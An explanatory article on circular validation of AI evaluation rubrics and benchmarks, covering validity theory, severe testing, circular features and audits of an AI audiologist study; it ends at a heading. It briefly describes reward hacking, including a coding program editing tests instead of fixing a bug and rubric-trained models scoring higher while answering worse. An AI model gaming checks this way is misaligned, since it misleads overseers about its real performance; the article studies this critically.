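# Validating an evaluation framework when the systems it scores were built to satisfy it

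## Why a system built to the criteria says little about the criteria

An evaluation framework, such as a rubric, rating scale, checklist or benchmark, is a set of items with rules for scoring a system on them. An item is any element that receives its own score, such as one line of a rubric or one question in a benchmark. People usually write a framework to measure a construct, which is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as clinical skill or usefulness. Validating the framework means gathering evidence that its scores track the construct. That evidence is hard to get when the only system with a high score is one that the framework's authors built while referring to its items.

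The simplest example comes from search engines. BM25 is a classic method that ranks documents by how well their words match a query. To test a ranking method, researchers need a list of relevant documents, traditionally chosen by human judges. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz jokingly imagines researchers who use BM25's own top 20 results as that list. BM25 would then get a perfect score, but nobody would have learned whether it finds useful documents or whether the list is any good. A better method would even lose points each time it ranked a useful document missing from the list above one that was on it. According to the University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, the fault is that the system being measured has defined the measure.

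Teams usually make this mistake over several steps. Suppose a team writes a twelve-item rubric for a chatbot that advises patients, with items such as "asks which medicines the patient takes" and "explains when to see a doctor". The team builds a chatbot that does these things, scores it, and reports 11 out of 12. This chatbot is built to the framework, meaning that the team designed, tuned or trained it to satisfy the items or something derived from them. If the team then cites the score as evidence that the rubric is good, its argument has the same fault as the BM25 list. This fault is called circularity, which means using a system's high score as evidence for a framework when the system's makers built it to that framework.

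### Validity and its kinds

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) take their definition of validity from the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of test scores for a particular use. On this view, which is widespread though not universal, validity depends on the claim someone wants to make. Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its accuracy on those problems is decent evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability, which Olympiad problems hardly test. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test items record.

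Testers have split validity into kinds, each with its own question. The first five in the table follow Salaudeen and colleagues.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | The question for the patient-advice rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items cover all the relevant cases | Does any item deal with a patient who leaves out a symptom? |
| Criterion | Whether scores agree with, or predict, an established standard | Do high-scoring chatbots also do well in an examination that medical schools trust? |
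| Construct | Whether scores measure the intended construct and only that | Does the rubric reward clinical skill, or long and polite answers? |
| External | Whether a finding holds for other systems, people, raters and tasks | Does the rubric also sort other makers' chatbots correctly? |
| Consequential | What happens once people act on the scores | Do makers neglect whatever the rubric leaves out? |
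| Internal | Whether a difference within a study is due to the cause that the study names | Did new training raise the score, or did the raters grow lenient? |
| Ecological | Whether test conditions match real use closely enough for results to carry over | Do scores from scripted patients hold for worried people typing at night? |

The team's 11 out of 12 answers none of the questions in the right-hand column.

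The phrase "internal validity" can mislead readers because it is used in two senses. In the strict sense it is about causes. Larsen, Lukyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *Validity in Design Science*, tie it to claims of causation, which researchers often support with randomized experiments. Papers that introduce a new framework often use the phrase loosely, to mean that the scale worked within their own study, for example that the raters agreed or the scores came out in a sensible order. A randomized comparison might have strong internal validity in the strict sense, by showing that training on the rubric raised the chatbot's rubric score, and still leave open whether the score has anything to do with clinical skill. Larsen and colleagues collected 2,418 candidate kinds of validity from roughly 7,500 sources, so it is safer to judge a study by what it compared than by the kind of validity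 it claims.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers call this the difference between verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification is the right one. Course slides from UC Irvine phrase the two as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" NASA's software engineering handbook describes validation as evaluating a project's artifacts, including its written requirements, to ensure that they define the right behaviours.

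Usage is not always this consistent. The UC Irvine slides also quote software engineer Barry Boehm's 1984 definition, under which validation means checking that finished software complies with its requirements. A team could satisfy that definition without questioning the requirements. When a paper describes its framework as validated, it is worth checking whether the authors mean more than this.

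When a team builds a chatbot to satisfy its own rubric, a high score verifies that the chatbot meets its specification. It also shows that the rubric's items are clear enough to build to and that the team can do so, but it doesn't test whether the rubric contains the right criteria.

Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, make a similar distinction for search systems between "apparent effectiveness", the score from an evaluation, and "actual effectiveness", the quality that people care about. The score exactly measures the gap between the system and the evaluation. The gap between the evaluation and its target is much harder to measure, and they observe that researchers have put relatively little effort into closing it. A perfect score closes the first gap but does not narrow the second. Thomas and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a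 human assessor who makes up a ranking for a query, grades it against the assessor's own labels, and concludes that it beats the baseline. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, see no fundamental difference between using a language model to grade documents and using one to re-rank them, so automated judges (programs that score systems in place of people) can lead to the same mistake.

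The second gap can be wide enough to reverse a conclusion. In early rounds of the Web Track at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, several teams tried using the links between web pages and concluded that links were at best no help and probably made results worse. Links are extremely helpful in web search, and Thomas and colleagues trace the error to tasks and relevance criteria that did not resemble real web use. A team that built its system to those criteria would have left links out. Its high score would have accurately measured how well the system met the criteria, even though leaving out links made it a worse search engine.

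### The argument in numbers

A likelihood ratio makes the point exact. It is the probability of a result if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Suppose first that the chatbots' makers had never seen the rubric, and that a chatbot with real clinical skill gets a high score with probability 0.8, while one without it does so with probability 0.1. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so a high score multiplies the odds that a chatbot has clinical skill by 8. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, ends with odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of about 0.89.

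When chatbots are built to the rubric, a good one almost always scores high, with probability 0.98. A bad one usually does too, say with probability 0.90, because its makers kept working until it satisfied the rubric's items. The ratio is 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, so a high score moves the undecided observer only from 0.5 to 0.52.

| Chatbots | High score if good | High score if bad | Likelihood ratio | Probability good after a high score |
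|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not built to the rubric | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Built to the rubric | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.52 |

The high score is weak evidence almost entirely because of the 0.90 chance that a system without the construct would also score high. If that chance were 0.50, a high score would raise the observer's confidence to 0.66, and if it were 0.10, to 0.91, slightly higher than for the chatbots built in ignorance of the rubric. A circular result is therefore weak to the extent that a system can be made to pass without having the construct, which depends on the items. Some gains are item-specific effects, where the score on one item rises with no gain in the construct and no improvement on other measures, as when a chatbot learns to append "see a doctor if this gets worse" to every reply. With other items, it may be nearly impossible to pass without acquiring some of the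 quality, and an evaluation can also change the quality it targets. One direct way to estimate the 0.90 is to build a decoy, a system made to score high without having the construct, and see how well it scores.

A low score, by contrast, would be quite informative. With the same figures, a chatbot built to the rubric scores low with probability 0.02 if it is good and 0.10 if it is bad, so a low score lowers the observer's probability that the chatbot is good from 0.5 to 0.17. For chatbots not built to the rubric, it falls to 0.18, almost the same. But with these numbers, a chatbot built to the rubric scores low only six times in a hundred, and teams seldom publish at that point because they go back and tune the chatbot.

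The result is even weaker evidence about the rubric than about the chatbot. The rubric may measure clinical skill, or it may measure something else, such as thoroughness of phrasing. A competent team can build a chatbot to satisfy either kind of rubric. If it succeeds 95 times in 100 in both cases, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and an observer who thought there was a 0.5 probability that the rubric measures clinical skill should still think so after seeing the result. One could argue for a ratio slightly above 1, because a badly confused rubric may contain conflicting items and so be harder to satisfy. But that bears more on whether the rubric is coherent than on whether it measures the right thing.

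### Severe tests and double dipping

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has built a general account of evidence around the same worry. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) writes that a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. In *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, Mayo (2014) splits this requirement into two conditions. The data must fit the hypothesis, and such a good fit must be improbable if the hypothesis is false. Circular validation easily meets the first condition but fails the second, because the team's chatbot would have scored 11 out of 12 even if the rubric had measured the wrong thing.

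Severity and likelihood ratios come from rival schools of statistics. Mayo's account assigns no prior probability to a hypothesis, whereas the calculation above began with a prior of 0.5. Mayo (2025) reports an objection from the other school, based on the likelihood principle. Under that principle, observed data bear on a hypothesis only through how probable the hypothesis makes them, so severity should play no part in the inference. This disagreement matters little for evaluation frameworks. Building a system to satisfy the items raises the probability that a bad system scores high, from 0.1 to 0.9 in the example, and both schools therefore treat the high score as weaker evidence.

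In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues used real brain-imaging data to demonstrate what they call double dipping, the use of one data set both to select what to analyse and to carry out the analysis. Double dipping distorts results whenever the reported statistic is not independent of the selection rule. In their demonstration, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects, judging whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in another. The analysts first used all the scans to select the voxels, small volumes of brain tissue, whose activity differed between conditions. They then split the scans properly, training a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones, to see whether brain activity revealed which task the person was doing and which category of object was on the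 screen.

The analysis appeared to reveal both the task and the object category, with accuracy above 90 percent where guessing would give 50. Kriegeskorte and colleagues then ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. After they corrected the voxel selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category dropped to about 75 percent and remained statistically significant.

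Two details of this experiment apply to evaluation frameworks. First, the analysts kept training and test data apart, but contamination had already entered when they chose the voxels. Similarly, a chatbot team cannot restore independence by scoring its system on fresh conversations if the framework's items guided the design. Second, the circular analysis produced accuracies above 90 percent for both a real effect and a spurious one. The finding about object categories was real, but only an analysis with independent voxel selection could distinguish it from the spurious one.

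The error was also common among careful researchers. Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed all 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57, and another 20 gave too little information to judge. In some papers the circular step may have been incidental or the distortion slight, and the reviewers could not measure how bad it was from the outside, so they did not conclude that the main claims of all those papers were wrong.

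### Whether used evidence can ever count

Philosophers still dispute whether evidence used to build a theory can support it at all. Evidence is "use-novel" if the theory's makers did not use it to construct the theory, and John Worrall was an early advocate of the view that such novelty matters. The strictest position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls the null support thesis, is that a theory never gains support from evidence that its makers built it to fit. Ronald Giere defended this position by arguing that such facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

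Colin Howson replied with the example of an urn that holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion drawn. The hypothesis comes straight from the draws, and by ordinary statistical standards they also support it very well. Mayo makes the same point with the average test score of the students in her class, which needs no evidence beyond the scores used to calculate it.

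Mayo argues that "the fit was guaranteed no matter what" can mean two things. One is that the procedure yields a fitting hypothesis whatever the data are, which is true of any average and harmless. The other is that it yields a fitting hypothesis whether or not the hypothesis is true, and only this ruins the evidence. Mayo recounts that after an accident, she searched near the scene for a car whose tail fin matched the dent in her 1976 Camaro. The police had the driver back into her car again, and the fin fitted perfectly and carried silver paint chips. She had used the dent both to find the suspect and as evidence against him, which was sound because a car that hadn't hit hers would be unlikely to match so well. By contrast, Immanuel Velikovsky held that a comet's near passes had caused the cataclysms in the Old Testament. When other record-keeping cultures had no record of such events,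 he inferred that the whole culture had suffered amnesia. His rule gives that explanation for every culture without such records, even one that never experienced the events.

A team that tunes its chatbot until the items pass is closer to Velikovsky than to the Camaro. Velikovsky adjusted his theory to fit the data, whereas the team can leave its rubric alone and adjust the data, since its chatbot produces the behaviour being scored. Some teams do both, rewording items after seeing what their system does well. A rule that only forbids constructing hypotheses from known data would not cover adjusting the data to fit the rubric. A severity requirement does cover it, because severity depends on how often the whole procedure would end in a good fit if the claim were false.

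Worrall has also given up the blanket ban, and his replacement suits frameworks especially well. *Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) separates the support that evidence gives to a specific theory from the support it gives to the general theory behind it. A nineteenth-century physicist who accepted that light is a wave could shine sodium light through two slits, measure the spacing of the bright and dark fringes, and calculate the wavelength. The fringes gave her conclusive reason to accept that wavelength, given that she already accepted the wave theory, but they gave a doubter no reason to accept the wave theory itself. Worrall compares her to a creationist who explains fossils as patterns that God put into the rocks. The fossils do establish that version of creationism for someone already committed to creationism, but they give no one a reason to be a creationist of any sort.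 The two cases have the same logical form, and the physicist's is stronger only because the wave theory had other evidence behind it.

Here the rubric corresponds to the general theory and the chatbot's quality to the specific one. A score of 11 out of 12 gives anyone who already trusts the rubric good reason to think well of the chatbot, but it gives everyone else no reason to trust the rubric, and so very little reason to trust the chatbot. Worrall's account also indicates what would help. Once the two-slit experiment had fixed the wavelength, the wave theory made a definite prediction about a different experiment with a single slit, and success there supported the theory itself. The counterpart for an evaluation framework is an independent measure of the same construct, one that played no part in building the system and that the system's developers did not make.

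Mayo and Worrall still disagree. Mayo holds that use-novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for good evidence. Worrall doubts that working out a class average tests anything, and thinks such examples are unrepresentative of the interesting cases in science. Others have thought the whole preference for novel evidence mistaken. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and suspected that hypotheses proposed before the data merely tend to have better grounds to begin with. His point is fair for rubrics too, since good prior research into what makes clinicians effective supports a rubric based on it, whatever the team's chatbot scores. The three need not agree about method to judge that score, which does not support the rubric by either Mayo's test or Worrall's. Keynes would look instead at the team's grounds for choosing its items.

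### Leakage, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Circularity is related to three better-known problems, but the remedies for those problems will not fix it. One is test-set leakage, which occurs when a test's questions or answers end up in a system's training data. New questions of the same type fix leakage but not circularity, because a system built to a rubric can meet the rubric's items on questions it has never seen.

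Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. It concerns how targeting a score affects the link between that score and quality. Circularity is a fault in an argument, and it remains one even when the score still tracks quality.

Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, such as when a coding program edits the tests instead of fixing the bug. A result can be circular without any reward hacking. Even if the patient-advice chatbot does exactly what each of the twelve items describes, as the team intended, the team still lacks evidence that those were the right twelve items.

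## Tracing how the system and the framework depend on each other

How much a reader can infer from a high score depends on how the system earned it. A reviewer can reconstruct that history with a dependence audit, which lists every route by which the framework could have shaped the system or the system could have shaped the framework. The reviewer then marks each item in the framework as targeted if at least one route connects it to the system, and untargeted otherwise.

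The audit needs dated versions of the framework, the system's prompts and design documents, a description of its training and tuning, and the instructions given to raters or automated judges. Putting these in date order helps show what could have influenced what. If the makers finished a chatbot before anyone wrote the rubric, they cannot have built it to the rubric, although someone may have written the rubric to suit the chatbot. If the records don't show whether the team targeted an item, the reviewer should mark it unknown and count it as targeted, since only the team can show otherwise.

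### Four routes

The most obvious way the framework can shape a system is through the system's design specification. The team behind the patient-advice chatbot might copy the rubric item "asks which medicines the patient takes" into the chatbot's instructions, paraphrase it, or derive a rule from it. A reviewer can check for all three by comparing the instructions with the rubric.

Items can also shape a system without being written into it, by serving as a training or tuning signal. A judge scores the system's outputs on the items, and training strengthens whatever scores well. An engineer who reruns the rubric after every prompt change and keeps the higher-scoring version does the same by hand. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on rubric scores in medicine and science. Even when a strong judge supplied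 the training scores, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that gave an overall verdict without it preferred the original. The gains were mostly in completeness and in items that reward mentioning something, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. Because all the judges were language models, the experiment doesn't settle which verdict was right, but it shows that the verdict can depend on whether the judge uses the items that trained the system.

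The system also influences the framework when a team revises the framework after seeing the system's outputs. For example, the team might read a reply that seems good, notice that it scored badly, and reword the rubric item responsible. This may well improve the rubric, because reading real replies is a good way to find what it overlooked, but it also moves the criteria towards whatever this particular system does. A version of the rubric dated later than the first scored run is a sign of this influence.

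The remaining way the system and the framework can depend on each other is through the data, and a team can create this dependence without noticing. It arises when a fixed rule computes the correct answer from information that the system also receives as input. Suppose one item in the patient-advice rubric is "recognises urgent cases", and the team labels a case urgent if the patient's temperature is above 39°C or their pain rating is above 7. If the chatbot receives both numbers, it can get a perfect score on this item by working out the two thresholds, without any other understanding of urgency.

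### Circular features

Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, call such inputs circular features. One of their examples is a liver failure score used in intensive care. The score runs from 0 to 4 and depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood, rising by a point as bilirubin passes each of 1.2, 1.9, 5.9 and 11.9. They trained a neural network on 45 clinical measurements, including bilirubin, and it predicted the score with 98.1 percent accuracy. Their analysis showed that the network had merely reconstructed the published thresholds.

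A system that relies on circular inputs can fail when those inputs are missing. In patent search, the task is to find earlier patents that bear on a new application, and researchers often build test data by treating the patents that an application cites as the relevant ones. Hagmann and Riezler gave one network the citations as inputs and withheld them from another. They scored both with F1, which combines how many of the relevant patents a system finds with how few irrelevant ones it returns. The first network scored 100 percent, but fell to 0 when they blanked out the citations at test time. The second scored 75.9 percent without using citations, so it was the only one that could help someone whose application did not yet have them.

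Hagmann and Riezler also devised a test for circular features that works even on a system whose training data nobody outside the team has seen. It has two steps:

1. Fit simple models to the labels, or to the system's own predictions, using every combination of inputs. Each model adds up a separate curve for each input, so a person can see what each one contributes. Look for the simplest model that reproduces the labels almost perfectly. The measure of fit, D², is 1 for a perfect reproduction and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.
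2. Add the remaining inputs. If their curves go flat, the inputs from the first step define the target and the others contribute nothing.

In the patent data, three citation indicators alone gave a D² of 100 percent. Two measures of text similarity alone gave 62 percent, but their curves went flat once the citations were in the model. The result is less clear-cut when a system has only some of the defining inputs. A network given the inventor's citations but not the examiner's scored 83 percent and still used the text.

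The simplest remedy is to keep the measurements that define the label out of the model's inputs. Another is to take labels from people instead of a formula. Hagmann and Riezler describe a dataset in which attending physicians recorded each day whether they thought a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their judgements agreed only weakly with labels computed from the official definition (κ = 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A model that reproduced the definition perfectly would therefore often have disagreed with the physicians.

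Riezler and Hagmann warn in their lecture slides that predicting a later label from earlier measurements can preserve the circularity, because a patient's measurements tend to resemble the previous ones. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) suggests forecasting the measurements and then applying the definition to the forecast. This makes the definition an explicit step, whereas a circular model applies it covertly, and the system gets credit only for the forecast.

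### A worked audit: the AI audiologist

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds text consultations about hearing problems in English and Chinese. The team built it on OpenAI's GPT-5, which they did not retrain. They added tools for reading test results, a search over audiology textbooks, and a playbook of 19 written rules.

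The playbook came from a loop over 73 training cases. In each case, the system consulted with a patient simulated by another language model. An automated evaluator scored the transcript on a 21-item rubric, explained its scores and proposed lessons, and a curator program turned the best lessons into rules. The system then repeated the consultation with the updated playbook, and the evaluator scored the new transcript. The team froze the playbook before the final comparison.

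In that comparison, the system handled 58 new cases, and 17 practising audiologists divided the same cases among themselves. Four audiologists, two per transcript, rated the transcripts on the same 21 items as before, without knowing which came from the system. The system scored higher in all 58 cases, with an average composite of 4.30 out of 5 against 2.96 for the 17 audiologists. Its lead was statistically significant on 20 of the 21 items.

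Li and colleagues published the rubric, the rules and the evaluator's prompts, so an outsider can do most of the audit. Every item served as a tuning signal, because the evaluator scored all 21 after every training consultation. Some items also have a matching rule, and Li and colleagues point to two of these. The item on providing information gives top marks for regularly checking that the patient understands, and rule 0009 requires the system to end its explanation of test results by asking "Does this make sense?" or inviting questions. The item on responding to emotions gives top marks for naming and validating them, and rule 0040 requires the system to validate a patient's fear before offering facts. The item on the breadth of the diagnosis probably has a matching rule too. It gives top marks to a list that includes reasonable rare diagnoses, and rule 0015 adds disease beyond the inner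 ear to the list in certain cases, "even if you ultimately rank it lower".

The other routes look less worrying because the team fixed the wording of the rubric's score levels in advance, and human raters, not a formula, judged the final consultations. But only journal editors and reviewers can see the system's basic instructions, so other readers cannot tell whether those instructions also echo the rubric.

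Li and colleagues also ran an ablation, a comparison that adds or removes components to see which ones matter. Adding only the playbook to GPT-5 raised the average score for history-taking by 0.65 points and for communication by 0.94, far more than the tools or the textbook search did. This is the most circular result in the paper, because the automated evaluator that scored it had also supplied the feedback used to produce the playbook. For an audit, the useful part of this result is the pattern across items.

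| Item | Closely matching rule | GPT-5 alone, then with playbook (automated evaluator) | Full system, then human audiologists (blinded raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's ideas, concerns, expectations and daily life | 0001 | 2.40, 4.20 | 4.43, 3.01 |
| Responding to emotions | 0040 | 1.93, 3.15 | 4.24, 2.70 |
| Providing information | 0009 | 1.36, 2.45 | 4.14, 2.78 |
| Clinical reasoning | None | 4.58, 4.57 | 4.35, 3.06 |
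| Written plan and practical aids | None | 2.99, 3.23 | 4.25, 2.33 |
| No fabricated recommendations | None | Not reported separately | 94%, 91% |

The playbook produced large gains on the first three items, each of which has a matching rule. It did not improve the clinical reasoning score, which was already near the top of the scale for GPT-5. GPT-5 had plenty of room to improve on the written plan, but the playbook has no rule requiring one and barely changed the score. Yet the full system beat the human audiologists by the widest margin on this item. That margin probably comes from GPT-5 or its basic instructions, and perhaps also from the audiologists' habits. Audiologists who usually hand patients a leaflet have little reason to type one into a chat window unless they know it will be scored.

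On fabrication, the difference between the system and the audiologists was well within what chance could produce. This evidence is too thin to show that the system's advantage was limited to what its rules covered, because both sides scored near the ceiling and the raters agreed poorly on this item. Li and colleagues caution against reading the null result as proof that the two are equivalent, or as evidence that the system was not simply maximising its rubric score. The result did not affect the composite, which leaves out all seven yes-or-no safety items, including this one.

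### Rules that scored well and need revision

Li and colleagues also compared the 19 rules with clinical practice and found several that clinicians would have to revise before anyone used the system with patients. Rule 0041 requires the system to list anxiety and depression as diagnoses when questionnaire scores are high, although diagnosing them is usually outside an audiologist's remit, and it includes no guidance for a patient who reports thoughts of self-harm. Rule 0043 bars the system from recommending urgent referral or steroids for a sudden symptom that a specialist has already seen, with no exception if the symptom gets worse. Rule 0130 allows only two turns for taking a history, which is hard to reconcile with rule 0004, which requires a thorough history over many turns.

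Li and colleagues left these rules in place so that the published system would match the one they tested. A rule could enter the final playbook only if the automated evaluator had tagged it as helpful at least two more times than as harmful. Rules that the team considers clinically unsound had therefore passed the rubric-based feedback. The team did not publish how often each rule was used in the 58 test cases, so the human raters may have had few chances to see the harm. Either way, the perfect record of wins did not reveal it.

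### New cases and new items

None of the 58 test cases appeared among the 73 training cases, so the playbook could not simply have stored the right diagnoses. The raters did not know which transcripts came from the system, so they could not knowingly favour either side. But neither precaution changes the rubric items. A system with a rule to ask "Does this make sense?" will also ask it of new patients, and a blinded rater will still award the mark. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blinding does not by itself resolve the circularity, because the raters used the same rubric.

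The comparison was also uneven. The 17 audiologists were not given the rubric for their consultations and were told to consult as they would in routine practice. The system's playbook was built from feedback on the rubric's 21 items across 73 cases.

Li and colleagues also repeated the procedure with a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. This run produced a separate playbook of seven rules, and the automated scores rose by 0.66 points for history-taking and 0.57 for communication. The result suggests that the method works on more than one model, but it adds almost no evidence about the rubric, because the team built both systems to the same items.

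New test items can reverse the verdict on a system. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small language model on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, a public set of health conversations. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were withheld from training. The same automated judge scored the same responses both times, so the difference came from the criteria. Withheld items like these also let a team estimate how much building to the test raised a system's score.

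The model improved on HealthBench criteria that were not copies of its training rubrics, so new wording alone may not make a test independent of them. New items in the same style can reward the same habits, such as mentioning many things in one long reply. It is safer to get new items from people who have seen neither the old rubric nor the system, and to ask them what a good consultation requires.

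### What the audiologist study does show

The study is good evidence for the narrower claim that a short list of written rules can get a general-purpose model to carry out particular consultation behaviours with new simulated patients, consistently enough for specialists to notice. All four raters scored the system higher on average, and its lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points when any one rater was left out, so the result doesn't depend on any single rater.

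The result is also evidence that the consultations were good, to the extent that the rubric has independent support. Much of the rubric has such support, because the team based the history-taking items on best-practice recommendations for audiologists and adapted the communication items from a consensus statement on how doctors should talk with patients.

The findings least exposed to circularity are those on items where the playbook made little difference. The automated evaluator already gave GPT-5 alone high scores for interpreting tests (4.54) and clinical reasoning (4.58). On these items, the blinded raters gave the full system 4.32 and 4.35, against 2.79 and 3.06 for the audiologists. The playbook can hardly account for gaps this large. These scores are still not independent, given the shared items and unpublished instructions, but they are more persuasive than the score for responding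 to emotions.

The study does not show whether specialists would still prefer the system's consultations without the 21 items in front of them. The team could easily have tested this by asking the raters for an overall preference before introducing the rubric.

### A rubric revised after its authors read the answers

*From Retrieval to Customer Context* (Raviraja G, Bagal and Chellingi, 2026) reports a case in which the systems' answers shaped the rubric, the reverse of what happened in the audiologist study. The researchers, who work at the company Enterpret, compared three systems that answer questions about customer feedback, using 9,432 public comments on the coding assistant Cursor. One system uses a prebuilt graph that links comments to themes and other information. The other two search the comments afresh for each question.

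The authors fixed the 30 questions before running the systems. They then scored the answers with a first version of the rubric, read the answers to the first 27 questions, and adjusted the automated judge's instructions to fit analysts' preferences better. After rescoring, they narrowed one more criterion in response to the answers to question 29, and rescored only that question. The answers to 28 of the 30 questions had therefore informed the rubric used to score them. The graph-based system scored 0.961, and the other two scored 0.710 and 0.651.

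The graph-based system beat the runner-up on 27 of the 30 questions, which would be very unlikely if the two were equally good under this rubric (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶). But Raviraja G and colleagues point out that this test rules out sampling noise, not bias in the rubric. If the revisions favoured one system's style of answer, adding more questions would only make the p-value smaller. The graph-based system also won on both questions that were not used in the revisions. The researchers call this a weak check because two questions carry little statistical weight and they wrote both in the same session as the rest.

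They therefore present the ranking as exploratory and call for what they consider a decisive confirmatory test, in which someone writes new questions after the rubric is final and nobody changes the rubric again. This test would show whether the ranking holds beyond the answers they had read, but not whether the rubric measures useful analysis, because it would still score answers by the same criteria. They note that the judge may give higher scores to answers with tables, explicit totals and links to grouped evidence, which are more common in one system's answers. Freezing the rubric would leave that possible bias in place for every new question. To test the rubric as well, they would need an independent measure, such as whether product teams make better decisions with one system's answers than with another's.

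### An audit form

A reviewer can record the audit in the table below, entering each item in every row that applies to it. If the row for untargeted items is empty, as it is for the audiologist study, the system's score cannot validate the framework, no matter how many cases the team ran.

| Route or status | What to compare | Items | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design specification | The system's instructions and design documents with the text of the items | | |
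| Training or tuning signal | The scores used to train, select or adjust the system with the items | | |
| Framework revised after seeing outputs | The dates of rubric versions with the date of the first scored run | | |
| Target computed from the system's inputs | The rule that sets the correct answer with the list of inputs | | |
| Unknown (count as targeted) | Whatever records are missing | | |
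| Untargeted | Records that rule out all four routes | | |

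## Deciding whether meeting the criteria produces the quality itself

A team can be right to target an item. Suppose a company builds its website to an accessibility checklist, adding text descriptions to images and making every button work from the keyboard. Blind visitors and people who cannot use a mouse can now do things on the site that they couldn't do before. A dependence audit would mark every entry on the checklist as targeted, but the improvement in accessibility is real.

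A reviewer can separate this case from the patient-advice chatbot by asking, for each item, whether raising its score by any available means, including the laziest, would also raise the construct.

### Reflective and formative items

Whether satisfying an item produces the construct depends on how the two are related. Psychometricians call an item reflective if it is an effect of the construct, as a fever is an effect of an infection. A doctor can learn a lot from a patient's temperature, but lowering it does not cure the infection. An item is formative if it is part of the construct. Keyboard controls, for example, are part of accessibility, so a team that adds them makes its product more accessible.

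The same item can be formative or reflective, depending on the construct. "Asks which medicines the patient takes" is formative if the construct is a complete medical history, because a history without the medicines is incomplete. If the construct is clinical judgement, the item is reflective. A clinician with good judgement asks because the answer may change the advice, whereas a chatbot with a rule can ask and then ignore the answer. A reviewer therefore has to settle what the framework claims to measure before classifying its items.

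A poorly worded item can also undermine a formative list. If an accessibility checklist requires only that every image have a text description, a developer can satisfy it by giving every image the description "image", which doesn't tell a blind visitor what the picture shows.

Designing to well-worded formative items is legitimate, but the list of items may be incomplete. A site could satisfy every item on the checklist and still be written in language that many people with learning disabilities cannot follow. The items may also matter little to anyone, or matter very unequally, so a site could score 19 out of 20 and lack the one item that lets a blind customer pay. The company's own high score provides no evidence about either problem, but watching disabled people try to use the site could reveal both.

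### The causal account of validity

A rival definition of validity rests on the idea behind reflective items. The professional standards for testing define validity as how well evidence supports an interpretation of the scores. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) treat it as a property of the test, which is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury expand, whether or not anyone has gathered evidence that it does.

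This account explains what goes wrong when a team builds a system to satisfy reflective items. Among ordinary clinicians, differences in skill may cause much of the variation in rubric scores. Once a team writes the rubric's items into a chatbot's instructions, the instructions cause the high score, and skill may have little effect on it. The account does not fit formative items, such as keyboard controls on a website, because accessibility doesn't cause a site to have them. A formative checklist is more like a definition, and its authors have to defend it by arguing that they chose the right parts.

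Even when the causal account fits, it can be hard to apply. In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) points out that its condition fails whether it is read strictly or loosely. If all variations in the attribute, and nothing else, must affect the result, then no intelligence test is valid, because motivation and mood also affect scores. If only some variations in the attribute must affect some results, then a valid measure of any remote consequence of intelligence is also a valid measure of intelligence. He concludes that nobody can judge how valid an instrument is without knowing what it is for.

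Larroulet Philippi also notes that validity is relative to a population and a setting. Mercury thermometers stop working below mercury's freezing point, and researchers do not assume that an anxiety scale validated in France is valid in Chile. Systems built to satisfy a framework are a new population in this sense. Even excellent evidence that a rubric sorts human clinicians correctly would not automatically apply to chatbots built to satisfy that rubric.

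Another reason for caution about such evidence comes from *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, in which Borsboom and the same co-authors accept that a hidden attribute can cause the differences in scores between people, but argue that this does not establish a causal link within any one person. Similarly, a rubric might rank a hundred clinicians well without showing how a change in one clinician's skill would affect their score, or how a change in their score would affect their skill.

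### Gaming and improvement

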